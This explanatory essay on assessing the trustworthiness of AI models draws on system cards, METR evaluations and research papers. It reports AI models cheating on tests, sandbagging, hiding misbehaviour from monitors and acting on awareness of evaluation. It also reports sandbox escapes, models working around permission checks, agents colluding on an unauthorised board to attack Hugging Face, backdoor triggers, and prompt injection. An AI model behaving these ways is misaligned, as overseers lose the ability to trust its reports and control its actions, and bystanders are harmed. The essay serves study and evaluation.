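| Vulnerability | Users getting round its safeguards | No evidence of a critical weakness |

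Each verdict is about a narrow question, and none is a finding that the model is trustworthy. The capability verdicts in the table mostly concern how the model could harm people or help others harm them. An owner who wants the model to keep his accounts would learn more from the tests of professional work elsewhere in such a card.

Anthropic also releases one model under two names, as its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Here Anthropic is the trustor and the users are the trustees, because Anthropic will let a vetted security firm use capabilities that it withholds from users it has not vetted.

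A model's good conduct towards one trustor is sometimes bad conduct towards another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. If a system prompt (the standing instructions of whoever deploys the model) asks it to state something it knows is false, it complies more often when it judges the falsehood fairly harmless. This may satisfy a company that wants its instructions followed, but not the customer who reads the answer. Like Jane with her friends' secrets, the model treats the two differently, so a score for honesty depends on which of them the tester has in mind.

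The categories also overlap. Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Anthropic lists this under alignment, its heading for what the model is disposed to do, but it is also a vulnerability, because a swindler could exploit it by pretending to be the boss.

In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The owner of the furniture firm did much the same when he lowered his estimate after hearing about his bookkeeper's debt.

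A verdict also depends on the threshold. Anthropic judged that using Mythos 5.2 did not double the pace of its AI research. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that the best estimate of the acceleration was 1.88 times, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.62 to 2.28, so nobody could confidently say that it was below 2. He adds that a day after the release Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. He and Anthropic mostly agree about what the model can do, but disagree about how sure a developer should be before it declares that a model falls short of a dangerous capability. His demand for more certainty is reasonable, because the consequences of being wrong could be very serious.

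### A capability figure that depends on conduct

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its *time horizon*. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

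GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting faults in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR's estimate of the model's capability therefore depended on how it treated those attempts.

| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
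| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The lowest one suits an owner who will accept only work done by the rules. It would mislead someone who has to protect a computer system from the model, because it counts every successful trick as a failure. The highest figure doesn't measure the model's true ability either, because a model that cheats on a task has shown that it can cheat, but may or may not be able to do the task by the rules. METR has to decide which conduct is acceptable before it can put a number on this capability.

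Capability also affects the assessment of intention. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of an earlier system card, quotes Anthropic's judgement that Claude Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far and also probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true, because if a model misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but does three times as much damage each time, the expected damage rises by half. The same reasoning applied when the owner considered giving a well-disposed bookkeeper full access to the bank account.

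METR finds it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models show far fewer faults, METR might worry more, because those models may have learned to escape detection. This reasoning can't be a general rule, or no model could ever improve its reputation by behaving well. It makes sense only when nobody can tell whether the faults have gone or have become harder to see, and METR thinks that finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

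Outside evaluators have less access, and their work often covers only part of what a trustor needs to know. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 over ten working days for its effect on AI research, and did not try to assess its alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In Coleman's terms, METR is an adviser, and a careful trustor would ask what it was free to say.

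### Good conduct during a test

An AI model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere, just as a bookkeeper who knows which week the auditor is coming can keep honest books for that week alone. This problem is called *evaluation awareness*.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by withholding relevant information from its users. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. However, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour, and that unawareness increased it. They therefore couldn't rule out that the rate fell partly because the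 model had become better at recognising tests.

Later models have made the problem harder. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always put such awareness into words, so reading its reasoning isn't enough to detect it. Researchers can also look for signs of it in the model's internal calculations.

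Anthropic did this for Mythos 5.2, using transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, which puts a model through thousands of simulated situations. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43 per cent of the transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. He complains that Anthropic hardly says how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without this information, a reader can't tell how far to discount the good results.

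If Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 43 per cent of the sandbox scenarios, and never broke out when it did, all its escapes would have occurred in the other 57 per cent. Its escape rate in those scenarios would be 3.1/0.57, or about 5.4 per cent, which is still far below the 21 per cent of Mythos 5.1. On these assumptions, evaluation awareness could hide part of the problem but couldn't account for most of the improvement. This conclusion would fail if the model recognised tests much more often than Anthropic could detect. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic accepts that the model's suspicions make its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

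Models can also do badly in a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In one scenario that OpenAI and Apollo described, o3 found a document saying that a model would not be deployed if it did too well on chemistry questions, and it deliberately got some of them wrong. A developer could therefore conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability that it is only hiding, just as an owner will underestimate his exposure if his bookkeeper pretends that she can't release payments. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored the use of Mythos 5.1 inside the company. But it also found that the model was unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks unnoticed, which it took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

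A developer who wants to argue that a model is safe has to rule out several combinations of ability and motive. The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) starts from the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then treats known misalignment separately from undiscovered misalignment, which it divides into two kinds. *Pervasive* misalignment would affect a model's conduct generally, and *context-dependent* misalignment would appear only in some circumstances. Hartshorne and May's work on schoolchildren raised a similar distinction.

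### Do models have a general character?

Training a model to misbehave in one kind of task can change its conduct in others, which suggests that its conduct doesn't consist only of separate habits. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without telling the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, for instance that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

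The researchers then changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, but the broad misconduct did not appear. The model had apparently learned something from the deception in the original examples and carried it over to other subjects. Similarly, people who learn that a bookkeeper pads her timesheet may conclude that she is dishonest rather than bad with timesheets.

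The result partly supports the idea that a model can have a fairly general disposition, good or bad. Even on the selected questions, though, the model usually gave an acceptable answer. The researchers also trained a version that behaved badly only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, so anyone who tested it without the phrase would have thought well of it. A general disposition can therefore depend on a condition the tester doesn't know about.

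The record of models in ordinary development is mixed too. Compared with earlier models, Mythos 5.1 is less likely to ignore explicit constraints or claim to have finished work it hasn't done. But it is more likely to go along with falsehoods under pressure. Someone who knew only how well it follows constraints would have guessed wrong about its honesty.

### Instructions from strangers

A stranger can plant instructions in the web pages or messages that an AI agent reads for its user, and so use the agent's access, as Tymshare's customer used the compiler's. Engineers call this *prompt injection*, and it is the clearest case of a vulnerability that testers measure separately.

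Recent models have improved on these tests. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported the best result yet on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic then found that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model on an outside benchmark of indirect injection, in which the instructions arrive inside material the agent handles. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as more resistant than Opus 5.

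Progress hasn't been steady, however. In May 2026, Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7, but Anthropic reported that its added safeguards closed the gap in practice. With those safeguards, a user could therefore be about equally safe with either model. If another company ran Opus 4.8 without them, its customers would be exposed to the model's lower robustness.

A low failure rate is less reassuring than it may seem, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 63 per cent. Thousands of firms may also use the same model, and someone who discovers a weakness in it may be able to use it against all of them, whereas a lender who wants to exploit bookkeepers' debts has to find each indebted bookkeeper separately. A second copy of the model would have the same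 weakness, so using it to check the first may add little protection.

### Agents that went beyond their task

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill at cyberattacks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI described the case in its August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR's account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

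METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They were very capable, no outsider had turned them against OpenAI, and they showed no sign of a grudge against Hugging Face. But they lacked a firm disposition to stop at the limits of the task, and they pursued success in the test further than anyone had authorised. A bookkeeper who breaks into the tax office to find out how inspectors mark returns may be devoted to the firm, but the owner should still not employ her. Hugging Face had entrusted nothing to the agents, so it was a bystander, like the villagers under the blue army's drone.

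An employer of 1,200 people can expect some to refuse to join a burglary and one to report it. About 500 of OpenAI's agents did not join the attack, but it still happened. Agents that can influence each other do not fail independently, so a developer who estimated the risk of a joint attack by multiplying 1,200 small chances of misconduct would have greatly underestimated it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes similar trouble on a smaller scale. In some cases Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, including on websites belonging to American government agencies. In others it worked around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal effects and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. In its internal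 use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model sometimes worked around permission checks or overstated what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses it monitored, or fewer than 100 per million, and the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

Doubts of this kind have also stopped a release. OpenAI had planned to make GPT-6.1 Astra public in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that the company dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Nobody had suggested that it was not capable enough. Staying within scope matters more as an agent becomes more capable.

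### Agents that trust other agents

AI agents also work in teams, where each has to decide how far to rely on the others. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measures an agent's trust by how much less it checks a partner's work when checking costs something. This is close to Nguyen's view that trusting something means no longer questioning whether it is reliable. The measure can be used without settling whether a machine can trust in a fuller sense.

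Chen had four agents play a series of escape games. Each agent knew the answer to one of four puzzles, and the team needed all four answers to get out. An agent could spend a coin to check a puzzle for itself, or offer a complete password. A correct password freed every surviving agent, while a wrong one eliminated the agent that offered it. If nobody offered a password, the game eliminated one agent at random. Three of the agents used the model under test. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could decide when it would be right.

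Some models check everything out of caution, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself with no memory of earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game. In the last column, the scripted partner gave a wrong answer in the first game and was reliable afterward.

| Model | No memory | Partner always reliable | Reduction | Partner failed once, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
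| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 73 per cent | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 58 per cent | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 85 per cent | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 76 per cent | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 41 per cent | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 8 per cent | 5.2 |

The four more capable models learned to check a reliable team far less, while the two smaller ones learned this weakly or not at all. After one early failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro went on checking about as much as if it had no memory of its partner. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on the partner that had failed, but the two Claude models checked all agents more, including those that had made no mistakes.

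Two failures close together did more lasting damage to trust than two far apart. With adjacent failures, 57 per cent of Sonnet's checks went to the unreliable partner, compared with 24 per cent when the failures were spread out, even though the second schedule included a more recent failure. Chen suggests that adjacent failures form a story about an unreliable partner. This response could be rational, since a run of errors may be a sign of a lasting fault, while isolated errors look more like accidents. But a long clean record afterwards should count as evidence against a lasting fault.

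Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never came to trust its partners, scored worst in every scenario where the partner sometimes failed. Ninety-nine per cent of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision, and hardly any from trusting a wrong answer. Chen concludes that agents should adjust their checking to the evidence, and that making them check as much as possible doesn't make a team safe. This is persuasive for Chen's game, which punishes delay, but the cautious model might do best in a hospital pharmacy, where a wrong dose may be far worse than a short wait. The samples were also small. Each model played only five series of games with an always reliable partner.

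The experiment leaves out much of what a trustor needs to consider. A wrong answer from the scripted partner could come from incompetence or sabotage, and the other agents had no way to tell which. They also learned about the partner only from its record, so if an outsider corrupted it after ten perfect games, the agents that had learned to trust it most would be the slowest to notice.

Language models can at least talk about ability and willingness separately. In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, researchers gave four models invented conversations between a professor and a prospective doctoral student. After the student missed a second deadline without asking for help, GPT-4o judged that the professor's trust in the student's competence had become fragile but that both were still willing to work together. It also wrongly claimed that the professor had asked for a clear methodological approach.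 Because the student was fictional, the study can't show whether the model would have been right to recommend him.

In *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?* (2024), Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman of Delft University of Technology studied how an agent might judge real people. Fifty-four people played an online game in a simple grid world. The researchers looked for behaviour that an agent could observe and use as evidence of a person's ability, benevolence and integrity, and so of whether that person could and would do a task. These cues had some influence, but a player's strategy and weighing of costs and benefits mattered more. An agent that sees a teammate ignore a request may wrongly conclude that she is unhelpful when she has decided that another job is worth more to the team.

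### Actual and perceived trustworthiness

Chen could set how reliable the scripted partner was and then observe how the other agents judged it. Outside a laboratory, nobody controls a partner's reliability. In *How Do We Assess the Trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) propose a *trustworthiness assessment model* that describes how a system's *actual* trustworthiness is connected to its *perceived* trustworthiness. Actual trustworthiness is how well the system meets a particular trustor's standards. Perceived trustworthiness is that trustor's estimate, which has to be based on cues such as test results, explanations or other people's opinions.

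The estimate can go wrong at several points. A cue may be irrelevant to what the trustor wants to know, or the relevant cue may be unavailable. The trustor may also miss an available cue, or notice it and draw the wrong conclusion.

Suppose the owner of the furniture firm is thinking of giving an AI agent the bank password, and looks for evidence in a system card. The card for Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, so he could easily miss the passage about unverifiable claims of authorisation, which is important to anyone who receives false invoices. Evaluation awareness also makes the behavioural tests less relevant to his office than they appear. If he reads in the news that Mythos 5.2 broke out of its sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, that figure isn't the chance that it will misuse his account. Anthropic chose tasks that the model mostly couldn't finish without breaking out, and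 matching invoices to payments seldom forces a choice between breaking out and leaving the work unfinished. For his purposes the figure could be much too high, or too low if a fraudster writes to the agent every day.
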